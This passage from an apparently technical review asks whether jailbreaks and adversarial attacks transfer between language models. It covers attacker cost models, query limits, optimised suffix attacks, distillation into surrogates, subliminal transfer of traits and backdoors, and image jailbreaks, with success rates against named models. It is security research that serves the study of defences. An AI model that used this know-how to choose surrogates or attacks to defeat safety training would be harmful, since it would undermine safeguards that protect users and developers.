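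Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are more common in practice. They base this conclusion on spam and phishing detectors, whose operators do not publicly release closely related models.

### What it costs to test a guess

An attacker who has developed an attack on a surrogate must still try it on the target. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, costs $c$ in money and time, and carries an extra cost $a$ if it fails and the defender notices. If the attempts are independent and the defender notices every failure, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the expected cost of one success is

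$$\frac{c}{p} + a\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is 1 and $a$ is 50. An attacker without a surrogate who succeeds 5 per cent of the time has an average cost of 970. If a surrogate raises the success rate to 40 per cent, the cost falls to 77.5, about a twelfth as much. Without the penalty for detection, it would fall from 20 to 2.5, or an eighth. Expensive testing therefore only partly supports the limited-knowledge view, because it deters attackers whose guesses are bad but makes a good surrogate more valuable to other attackers.

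Several studies suggest that the penalty $a$ is substantial. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that when a security system flags a query as bad, the user's account can be throttled or suspended. Existing attacks made many such queries. The paper's redesigned versions make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, though some need far more queries in total. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), stealthy attacks of this kind could send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

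Many systems don't allow that many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". About 36 per cent said that outsiders could not query their system. Roughly 15 per cent allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share allowed an unlimited number. Eight of the 11 published black-box evasion attacks in their comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that fewer than 5 per cent of respondents allowed. Some systems accepted inputs but showed outsiders no result. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer partly because an attacker who gets no feedback has to rely on it.

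The survey is a poor guide to chat assistants, however. It excluded people who worked only with services like ChatGPT. A company that sells access to a closed model wants customers to send millions of queries, so an attacker can easily hide questions among them. Account bans also do little to hinder an organisation that can open thousands of accounts, as Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories did.

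Developers can still make testing take more queries by revealing less. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much each response tells an attacker about whether the attack is working. Across several language models, the number of queries an attacker needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to that amount, so halving the information per response would roughly double the queries needed. Word probabilities and visible reasoning can both reveal this information, which gives companies a reason to hide them.

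Queries are only part of what an attack requires. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise in phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human time. A surrogate may save queries and still not be worth using if an expert needs several weeks to prepare attacks on it.

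Published success rates may overstate attackers' chances for other reasons. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that the attacks work less well against real cloud services. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and that academics carried out others without malice.

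### Attacks that need no information about the target

Industry practitioners who discussed this research at a seminar in 2022 repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess", which could sum up the common-task view. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then looked at about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks that phishers have known for decades.

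The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would have been confident about it. Apruzzese and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that real attackers compute gradients. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relays a similar judgement about network intrusion detectors. It reports that outsiders cannot query them and that the most practical attacks on them are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model.

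For language models, supporters of the common-task view can cite *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposes two reasons why safety training fails, though it does not argue that the task is to blame.

Wei and colleagues call one of these "competing objectives". Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but an attacker can write an input for which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing text that pretraining made very unlikely. To test the idea, the researchers changed the part of two such attacks that was supposed to cause the conflict. On GPT-4, the success rate of one fell from 22 to 6 per cent, and that of the other from 25 per cent to zero.

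The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests written in forms it hasn't learned to refuse. One of the attacks put the request into an encoding that large models learn to read from web text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests, and 91 per cent of its responses were unclear. GPT-4, the more capable model, understood them and gave a forbidden answer to 34 per cent. A filter that runs on a less capable model may likewise fail to recognise what the main model can read, which weakens the limited-knowledge view's case for relying on outer layers.

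Without access to weights or training data, Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing. On each model, every request succeeded with at least one attack. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded for 96 per cent of requests on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude. The researchers judged the answers by hand and counted any that addressed the request, without checking their accuracy. These models are now more than three years old, so the rates are not evidence about current ones.

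The results for single attacks look different. Of the 26 attacks that worked at least once on GPT-4 in the first set of requests, 10 never worked on Claude. Of the eight that worked on at least half the requests to GPT-4, three succeeded between 66 and 84 per cent of the time on Claude, and the other five succeeded 9 per cent of the time or less. All the role-play attacks failed on Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. An attacker who knew that could have skipped them.

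An attacker who can try everything doesn't need information about the target, but one limited to a few attempts would benefit from it. Information can partly replace queries, and vice versa, so how useful a surrogate is depends on how difficult or expensive it is to test attacks on the target.

Later work has mostly adopted the two explanations without settling whether they are right. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. The success of such combinations is weak evidence for either explanation in particular, since the best attacks in *Jailbroken* combined techniques of both kinds. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis, says the reasons for these failures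 are still not understood well enough, and tries to refine the account by sorting inputs by the stages of training that covered them. Wei and colleagues were also cautious about their account, which they could confirm only indirectly because they had no access to how the closed models were trained.

Two further studies show attacks that work on several models, but neither establishes why. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran five families of attack on seven open-weight models, with an attacker who knew nothing of the system prompt, training data or safety training. Obfuscation, which disguises a request, had some success on every model. But some success is a low bar, especially since the study counts partly harmful answers as successes, and three of the seven models are versions of Llama. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), the attacker tries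 to slip text past a language model that classifies it, for example as spam, and may not know which model that is. The attack works whether the attacker develops it on the target or on a different model. Either the models' common task or their shared ingredients could explain these results.

### Whether a common recipe counts as similarity

Defenders of the shared-ingredients view have a good reply, because Wei and colleagues call jailbreaks "inherent to how models are currently trained" and do not say that they follow from the job of being an assistant. They suggest that competing objectives probably stem from the quantity that training optimises, and their example is the published objective for InstructGPT, whose training method GPT-4 inherited. That objective penalises the assistant for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so training trades safety off against pretraining from the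 start. They suggest that a full solution may require developers to abandon pretraining followed by fine-tuning. On this account the weakness is a property of the learning algorithm, one of the four components $(D, X, f, w)$, and it appears in many models because their developers copied the same training method.

The reply explains why attacks carry over, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs to know anything. Somebody who finds a jailbreak on a website and pastes it into a chat window is exploiting a common recipe without having heard of it. A surrogate adds nothing for that person, however similar the models are. Similarity between models could therefore make attacks carry over even if studying one model doesn't improve an attacker's chances against another.

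To tell whether jailbreaks work because of the training recipe or because of the task itself, researchers would need a capable assistant trained in a fundamentally different way, for instance with safety built in from pretraining. If the usual jailbreaks also worked on it, the problem would probably be the task, since any assistant must follow strangers' instructions and refuse some of them. If those jailbreaks failed, the recipe would be the better explanation.

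### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions about experiments that researchers can run. Each prediction corresponds to a rough value on the gap-closed measure, where 1 means that keeping the weights secret gives no protection.

| Test | Shared ingredients | Limited knowledge | Common task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and dissimilar pairs of models | Attacks carry over more often between models that share more ingredients | The same tendency, but so uneven that the attacker must test each attack on the target | Attacks carry over about equally often, once researchers allow for how vulnerable the target is |
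| Models of common descent | Attacks carry over best of all | The guess improves, but later training and added filters can spoil it | A relative is no better a guide than an unrelated model of similar ability |
| Strongly defended targets | A surrogate still helps, above all one with similar refusal training | Surrogates help least here, because outsiders cannot copy the defences | Surrogates add little, and persistent generic attempts still get through |
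| Gap closed | Near 1 | Between 0 and 1, and lower for better-defended targets | Near 0, because plain querying does almost as well as having the weights |

Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs of models is the best test of the common-task view, since similarity should matter under both of the other views. Those two views differ mainly over strongly defended targets. If attacks developed on a surrogate work well against undefended models but fail against defended ones, that would support the limited-knowledge view, because the attacker would have learned little about the defenses from ordinary pretraining data. The common-task view could also explain that result if generic attacks still worked against the defended models.

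Pairs of truly dissimilar models are hard to find, because nearly every chat assistant is built in the same basic way. Researchers can vary only what two models share beyond that, such as a developer, a base model or a teacher model.

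## Does descent from another model pass on its weaknesses?

A model descends from another if it started from that model's weights or learned from its outputs. Attackers could exploit both kinds of descent, because someone who cannot inspect a closed model may still be able to inspect its parent, its student or another model with the same parent, and these related models may fail in the same ways. Researchers who attack language models conjectured this in 2023, and others have since tested parts of it.

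### The Vicuna conjecture

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program used the weights of open-weight models to find strings of text that made those models likely to comply with harmful requests, and they then tried the same strings on closed models. The open-weight models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small models that other researchers had made by further training Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's makers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, so it had learned partly from GPT-3.5, one of the closed models they attacked.

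The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Surrogate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (better of two simple baselines) | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three strings joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
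| Any of the four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Newer models seemed harder to attack, since attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and hardly ever on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned that this might be misleading. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models, and Vicuna is roughly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks may have worked better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because the attackers had access to Vicuna but no similar copy of Claude 2. They proposed testing this by distilling similar models from Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks became more successful.

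Their results support the conjecture less than the bottom row suggests. The strings developed on Vicuna alone worked about equally well on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model that played no part in training Vicuna. If descent had been the main cause, Vicuna's teacher should have been the easiest target. GPT-3.5 moved ahead when the researchers added Guanaco, and far ahead when they joined three strings into one. But they found that the long string often left GPT-4 unable to understand the request, so that it asked for clarification, and this has little to do with who taught Vicuna. (The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat generous. Its answers varied from one attempt to the next, and the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers complied. The other closed models got one attempt per string.)

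Claude 1 and Claude 2 also differ by 46 percentage points in the bottom row, although neither model's outputs were used to train Vicuna. Most of that difference must therefore come from the targets. Zou and colleagues mention one possible cause, a filter that seemed to screen messages on Claude's website but not in its programming interface.

They also ran something close to their proposed test. They developed strings on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, and these strings did better on average against a group of closed models than strings from other surrogates. The average doesn't show whether the gain came on Claude, as the conjecture predicts, or on every target. Models trained on Claude's outputs might be better surrogates for any model.

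The table gives only a lower bound on the gap-closed measure. With the top row as $S_{\text{none}}$ and the bottom row as $S_{\text{inferred}}$, the bound is 0.86 for GPT-3.5, 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.66 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for Claude 2. These figures overstate how much the surrogates helped, because the strings had four tries at each request and the baseline had one. The baselines also took no skill. Wei and colleagues did far better on GPT-4 that year without any surrogate, though on different requests. For attackers that skilled, the surrogates may have added nothing on GPT-4.

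### Measuring how alike two models are

Descent is hard to study directly because companies rarely say which models were used to train others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) instead measures the similarity between two models' internal states. The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. It tested them on a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, producing about two million answers.

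Another language model scored every answer from 0, for a safe or irrelevant one, to 1, for one that fully served the harmful request. Angell and colleagues define the strength $\mu$ of an input $x$ against a model $M$ as the mean of its ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, and its success $\delta$ as the highest of them:

$$\mu(x, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \delta(x, M) = \max_j s_j$$

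The repetition was necessary because, for nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1. A study that collects a single answer, as Zou and colleagues did for each string on GPT-4 and Claude, can therefore miss attacks that would have worked on another try.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used a version of the neighbour method that Huh and colleagues had applied to images and captions. They took each model's internal state at the end of 10,000 harmless prompts, about four-fifths of the way through its layers, and used 100 neighbours per prompt. Let $G_A$ be the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ the same for model B. The similarity is the number of pairs that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

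$$m(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If the two models share $s$ of the 100 neighbours on average, the score is $s/(200 - s)$. Two models that share half of the neighbours score one third. Chance alone would give about 0.005.

This choice avoids both distortions that Gröger and colleagues described, because the score depends on neighbours and the researchers compared one fixed depth in every model. However, they picked that depth because it predicted transfer best, which slightly inflates the result.

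To measure transfer, the researchers counted an input as successful against the target if $\delta$ was at least 0.5, and calculated how well the input's strength against the source predicted this. The transfer score is the probability that a randomly chosen successful input was stronger against the source than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 means that strength against the source predicts success no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every successful input was stronger against the source than every failed one. Because the score compares inputs within one target, a target that is easy to attack does not get a high score for that reason alone. This addresses the target's vulnerability, one of the two factors that Demontis and colleagues identified.

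No pair of very similar models had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity therefore looks sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The common-task view could explain the dissimilar pairs. Some of the 33 techniques work better than others on almost any assistant, so one model's failures would predict another's even if the two had nothing else in common.

The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. Only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation across all the models loose. He also pointed out that pairs from different families were less similar than pairs from the same family, whose members often learn from the same data or from each other. The correlation therefore doesn't distinguish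 the effect of similar internal states from that of a common origin.

An audience member offered Llama before and after refusal training as a counterexample. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such a case, but replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, which makes it more striking that the measure predicts jailbreaks at all. His reply is fair about the overall pattern, but the situation in the counterexample is common, because many companies start from a public model and add their own refusal training.

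### Training a student on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues next made some pairs of models more alike on purpose and checked whether more attacks carried over. Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar test, but here the teachers were open-weight models. Each student learned from a teacher in another family. Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B from Gemma-2 27B (the numbers give the billions of weights). The teachers received only harmless instructions, which mimics an attacker who wants to avoid a closed provider's attention. The researchers added the students' own refusals of harmful requests to the training data because further training can wear refusals away.

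Similarity between student and teacher rose quickly during training and then levelled off. The student of Gemma-2 27B gained the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that it shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours with its teacher before training and about 59 after. The other two students gained 0.10 to 0.12. Few pairs among the original 20 models had scored above 0.5. Similarity barely changed when the researchers distilled one Llama model into a smaller one. They suggest that a student has a limited capacity to copy its teacher, and note that models in one family often already share training data or a teacher.

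Attacks also carried over better after the training, for all three pairs and at every attack strength tested. The paper charts the gains, and Angell described their size in his talk. On the fixed benchmark attacks the gain was "a little bit marginal", though it was larger for larger models. On attacks that the researchers optimised against the student, it was marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50 per cent for the middle pair and higher for the largest. These gains are relative, so a 50 per cent gain would raise a success rate of 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

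The result is harder to interpret because the rates cover only inputs that were strong against the student, averaging how well those inputs did against the teacher. Suppose 100 inputs beat the student before training, and 40 of them also beat the teacher. Training then teaches the student to resist 30 of the inputs that the teacher already resisted. Of the 70 that are left, 40 beat the teacher, so the rate rises from 40 to 57 per cent, although the teacher is as vulnerable as before and the student has inherited only its strengths. An attacker still benefits, because fewer attempts on the target fail.

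In at least one case, a model trained on another's answers came to share its resistance to a jailbreak. Qwen-2.5 7B was very vulnerable to a well-known role-play jailbreak, which had an average strength of almost 0.9 against it, while Llama-3.1 8B resisted it. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse the jailbreak. Angell treated this as an interesting example and drew no general conclusion. Llama's answers may have passed on some of its caution, but the refusals in the training data could also have made Qwen more cautious in general. A better test would train students on different teachers and check whether each student predicts its own teacher's failures better than the other teachers' failures.

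The three researchers later published a revised version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026). They had first written that similarity "causally improves" transfer, but in the published abstract they wrote that increasing similarity "systematically increases transfer". The more cautious wording suits the evidence, since distillation changes much more about a student than its neighbour score. The new version also reports that jailbreaks built on an invented persona transfer far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues argue that persona attacks exploit representations of ordinary language that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand an encoding that worked on GPT-4.

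*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* gives internal similarity a smaller role. It proposes that attacks through inputs all models take in directly, such as text, transfer readily, while attacks on internal states transfer only between models whose internal geometries correlate. It groups image attacks with attacks on internal states, because each model that handles both images and text converts images in its own way. If so, many text jailbreaks would transfer between models that are not especially alike, as they did for some of the dissimilar pairs.

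Angell and colleagues tested three teacher-student pairs, one optimised attack and only transformers that handle text. The largest teacher had 27 billion weights and the largest student about half as many. A closed frontier model and the best student an outsider could afford would probably differ more in ability. Angell also remarked that most models now resist the string attacks of 2023.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

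A teacher's ordinary answers show its style and habits fairly openly, so a student trained on them picks some of these up. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a more surprising effect, called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains the procedure. Researchers give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They fine-tune a student on the numbers and then ask it about animals. The student can come to share the teacher's preference for cats, although the fine-tuning data never mentions them.

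*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, can pass between models in the same way as a harmless taste for cats. Removing suspicious text from the training data would not stop this transfer, because the text contains nothing suspicious.

In the original experiments the effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this by the way networks learn, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$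 to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether that step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever $x$ is. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore can't push the student directly away from the trait and will usually pull it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the inequality no longer holds in general. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so this is an approximation.

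Later work examined how subliminal learning happens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or word fragments. When they masked those positions during training, the effect mostly vanished. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that close-to-random structures in a teacher turn its bias into slight shifts in its output, and that only a student with the same structures can recover the bias from those shifts. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* studied a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on the teacher's outputs brought the student's internal states into line with the teacher's, and the hidden transfer disappeared as the weights drifted, however accurate the teacher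 was. This links subliminal learning to the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured, although a network that reads digits is very different from a chat assistant.

Researchers now dispute how far the effect extends. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the pretraining data and its order, the size and the architecture, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them. Its models had not been through post-training, so the experiments provide little evidence about refusals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central finding but found essentially no effect in Ministral, and a much larger one in Qwen than in Gemma.

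*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation could not be checked for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably. The objection does not apply to the experiments of Angell and colleagues, who retrained all the weights of their student models.

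Few of these studies look at jailbreaks. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They altered the internal states of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by varying amounts, trained students only on harmless data, and tested the students with prompts from a jailbreak benchmark. They wanted to measure behavioral transfer, for which they considered the existing evidence only qualitative.

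The hidden channel is probably of little use to an attacker on a closed frontier model. An outsider who distils Claude into an open-weight model starts from different weights, so any resemblance must come mainly from the visible content of Claude's answers, as it did between Llama and Qwen. Customers of a fine-tuning service start from the closed model's own weights, but they can't inspect the resulting student.

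### Closed models built on a public base

The situation changes if the closed model started out as a public one. A company may download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and sell access to the result without releasing the new weights. An outsider who works out which base the company used knows the input representation $X$ and the architecture exactly. The target's weights are

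$$w = w_0 + \Delta$$

where $w_0$ is public and only the change $\Delta$ is secret. This is a far better estimate of $w$ than any surrogate could give for GPT-4. The inequality above also applies, since an outsider's copy of the base starts from the same $w_0$ as the target. Here the hidden channel might help an outsider imitate a closed model, if the effect is as general as its discoverers thought.

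Knowing the base helps more when a model's weaknesses lie in $w_0$ than when they lie in $\Delta$. The base largely determines how a model understands text, but further training by the model's owner may change what it refuses. Llama before and after refusal training shows that two models can agree almost completely on how they understand text and hardly at all on what they refuse. Knowing the base should therefore help most when the owner added little safety training. When the owner added a lot, the examples and recipe used in that training matter more, and outsiders don't have them.

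The experiments by Zou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much later training matters, because Vicuna and Guanaco are both versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on different data. Strings developed on Vicuna alone worked on 2.6 per cent of requests to Claude 1, while a string developed on both models worked on 37.6 per cent. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 34.5 to 29.1 per cent. Part of that drop may be luck, since the Vicuna figures give the better of two strings and the others come from a single string. The surrogates trained on Claude's outputs were also versions of LLaMA, and they too did better than the rest. For these targets, how well attacks transferred depended a good deal on the surrogate's fine-tuning data, even with the same base model. But none of the targets was built on LLaMA.

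Attack strings developed on the smallest Vicuna nearly always worked on larger Vicunas. Each LLaMA size has its own weights, so the Vicunas shared a training recipe, fine-tuning data and probably most of their pretraining text, but no starting weights. The shared recipe and data were enough for the attacks to transfer in this case. However, Vicuna was an easy target for such attacks, so these results can't show much about inheritance.

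None of these experiments varied the base model, the training recipe and the data one at a time against a single target. Kim and colleagues separated some of these factors for wrong answers on exams, but not for jailbreaks.

Fine-tuning also weakens refusals, whatever the model's ancestry. When Angell left refusals out of the training data, the students lost their safeguards completely, although they had learned only from harmless answers. Even training on refusals can make models less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used LoRA to teach three open-weight models the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They hoped to make the models safer in languages other than English, but the training compromised their safety.

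A company that fine-tunes a public model can end up with a service that is easier to attack than the original. If jailbreaks developed on the base model work on the service, the service may have inherited the base's weaknesses, or it may now answer the same requests without any jailbreak. To tell these apart, researchers can first send the plain requests to both models, then test whether jailbreaks developed on the base work better on the service than equally strong ones developed on an unrelated model.

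## Do optimised attacks carry over between separately trained models?

An attacker who knows of no family link between a surrogate and a closed model can rely only on their general similarity in data, design and training recipe. Attacks optimised by a program are a good test of whether that is enough, because researchers know exactly which model was used to optimise the input and can try it on others. If the target is also open-weight, they can attack it directly and measure how much less effective the attack is when optimised on a surrogate.

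### Early explanations from simpler classifiers

Research on image and malware classifiers supplied the first explanations of transfer. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Suppose an attacker changes an input by a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$. If $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\varphi$ the angle between the two, the target's error rises by roughly

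$$\varepsilon\, g_t \cdot \frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g_t \rVert \cos\varphi$$

An attacker with the target's own weights would follow $g_t$ and raise the error by $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$, so $\cos\varphi$ is the fraction of that increase an attacker gets by using the surrogate. At an angle of 60 degrees, the fraction is half. Demontis and colleagues call this agreement in direction gradient alignment, and in their analysis transfer also depends on two other quantities. One is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the target is. The other is the variance of the surrogate's error. A complex surrogate has an irregular error surface, so the search can settle on an input that exploits a quirk of that one model and may fail even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates therefore usually work better.

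In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they found on average about 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which changing an image caused an error, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the figures were 15 and 2. They also found that the boundary between two digits is in nearly the same place in different models, so an attack that goes a little past one model's boundary usually crosses the other's.

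The models in these tests had learned the same task from the same collection of digits, so they had more in common than chat assistants from two different companies. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models were accurate and easy to attack directly.

Attacks can also transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes that this seems to contradict explanations based on similar boundaries, since similarity is the same in both directions. The formula above could explain the asymmetry, because $\lVert g_t \rVert$ depends on which model is the target, even though the angle $\varphi$ does not.

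### Targets with stronger post-training

The strings that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 seemed to show that optimised attacks also transfer between language models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open-weight models. They ran the same kind of search on three of Zou and colleagues' surrogate groups, all made up of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and produced three strings from each. They used a separate safety classifier to judge which answers were harmful, and scored each string by how much adding it to the requests raised the share of harmful answers.

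Transfer was inconsistent. Strings from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and strings developed on Vicuna alone worked on its relative Guanaco. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models, the average increase was zero. Unlike the models the strings affected, these three had been through preference training. Meade and colleagues then developed strings on one or two preference-trained models at a time. Those strings did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

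We can't learn much from that last result, because the strings hardly worked on the models they were made for. On Llama-2-13B-Chat the average increase was 4 percentage points. If an attack fails on its own surrogate, we can't use it to judge whether the surrogate resembles the target. In the gap-closed measure, $S_{\text{weights}}$ was so low that there was almost no gap to close.

The better evidence about post-training comes from a comparison of several versions of Llama-2-7B. Meta made the chat version with preference training. Meade and colleagues made three others by fine-tuning the base model on examples: one on conversations that included the chat version's own answers, one on a set with a few hundred safety demonstrations, and one on answers that a base model had generated under written guidelines. On plain harmful requests, the three gave harmful answers on average 0.2, 2.1 and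 4.8 per cent of the time, almost as safe as the chat version, which gave none. But direct attacks succeeded against all three within the first few steps of the search, while the chat version resisted them. Fine-tuning on the chat version's answers had taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests but not to resist attacks.

All four models share their starting weights, so the difference must come from later training. This does not show that preference training always protects a model. OpenAI had used it on GPT-3.5, yet Meade and colleagues confirmed that the strings worked on that model, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They are wary of drawing conclusions from either model, since OpenAI may have patched them or put filters in front of them.

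### Attacks that fit the surrogate too closely

An attack may fail to transfer even when the target has weak post-training. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied models that take an image and text and answer in text. A vision network processes the image, and a connector passes the result to a language model. The researchers optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests, then tested those images on more than 40 open-weight models.

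Every optimised image broke the model it was made for, usually in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. (Building a vision-language model tends to undo some of that training by accident.) But images made on any one of 30 models had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision network or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once broke all eight but none of the models outside the group.

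Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for pairs of models so similar that attacks should transfer easily between them. The table gives approximate scores from Claude 3 Opus, which judged how harmful and useful the answers were.

| Target's relation to the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 15–30% | 87.5% |
| Same starting parts, extra training data | 15% | 40–60% |
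| Same model after three passes through its data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Same starting parts, trained in two stages instead of one | Not given | No transfer |

These targets were easy to break, unlike the preference-trained models in the study by Meade and colleagues. An attacker with the weights would nearly always succeed, but an attacker with only a surrogate nearly always failed, so the gap closed was close to 0 for most pairs. This is the clearest evidence, at least for images, against the argument that models built from similar ingredients have similar weaknesses.

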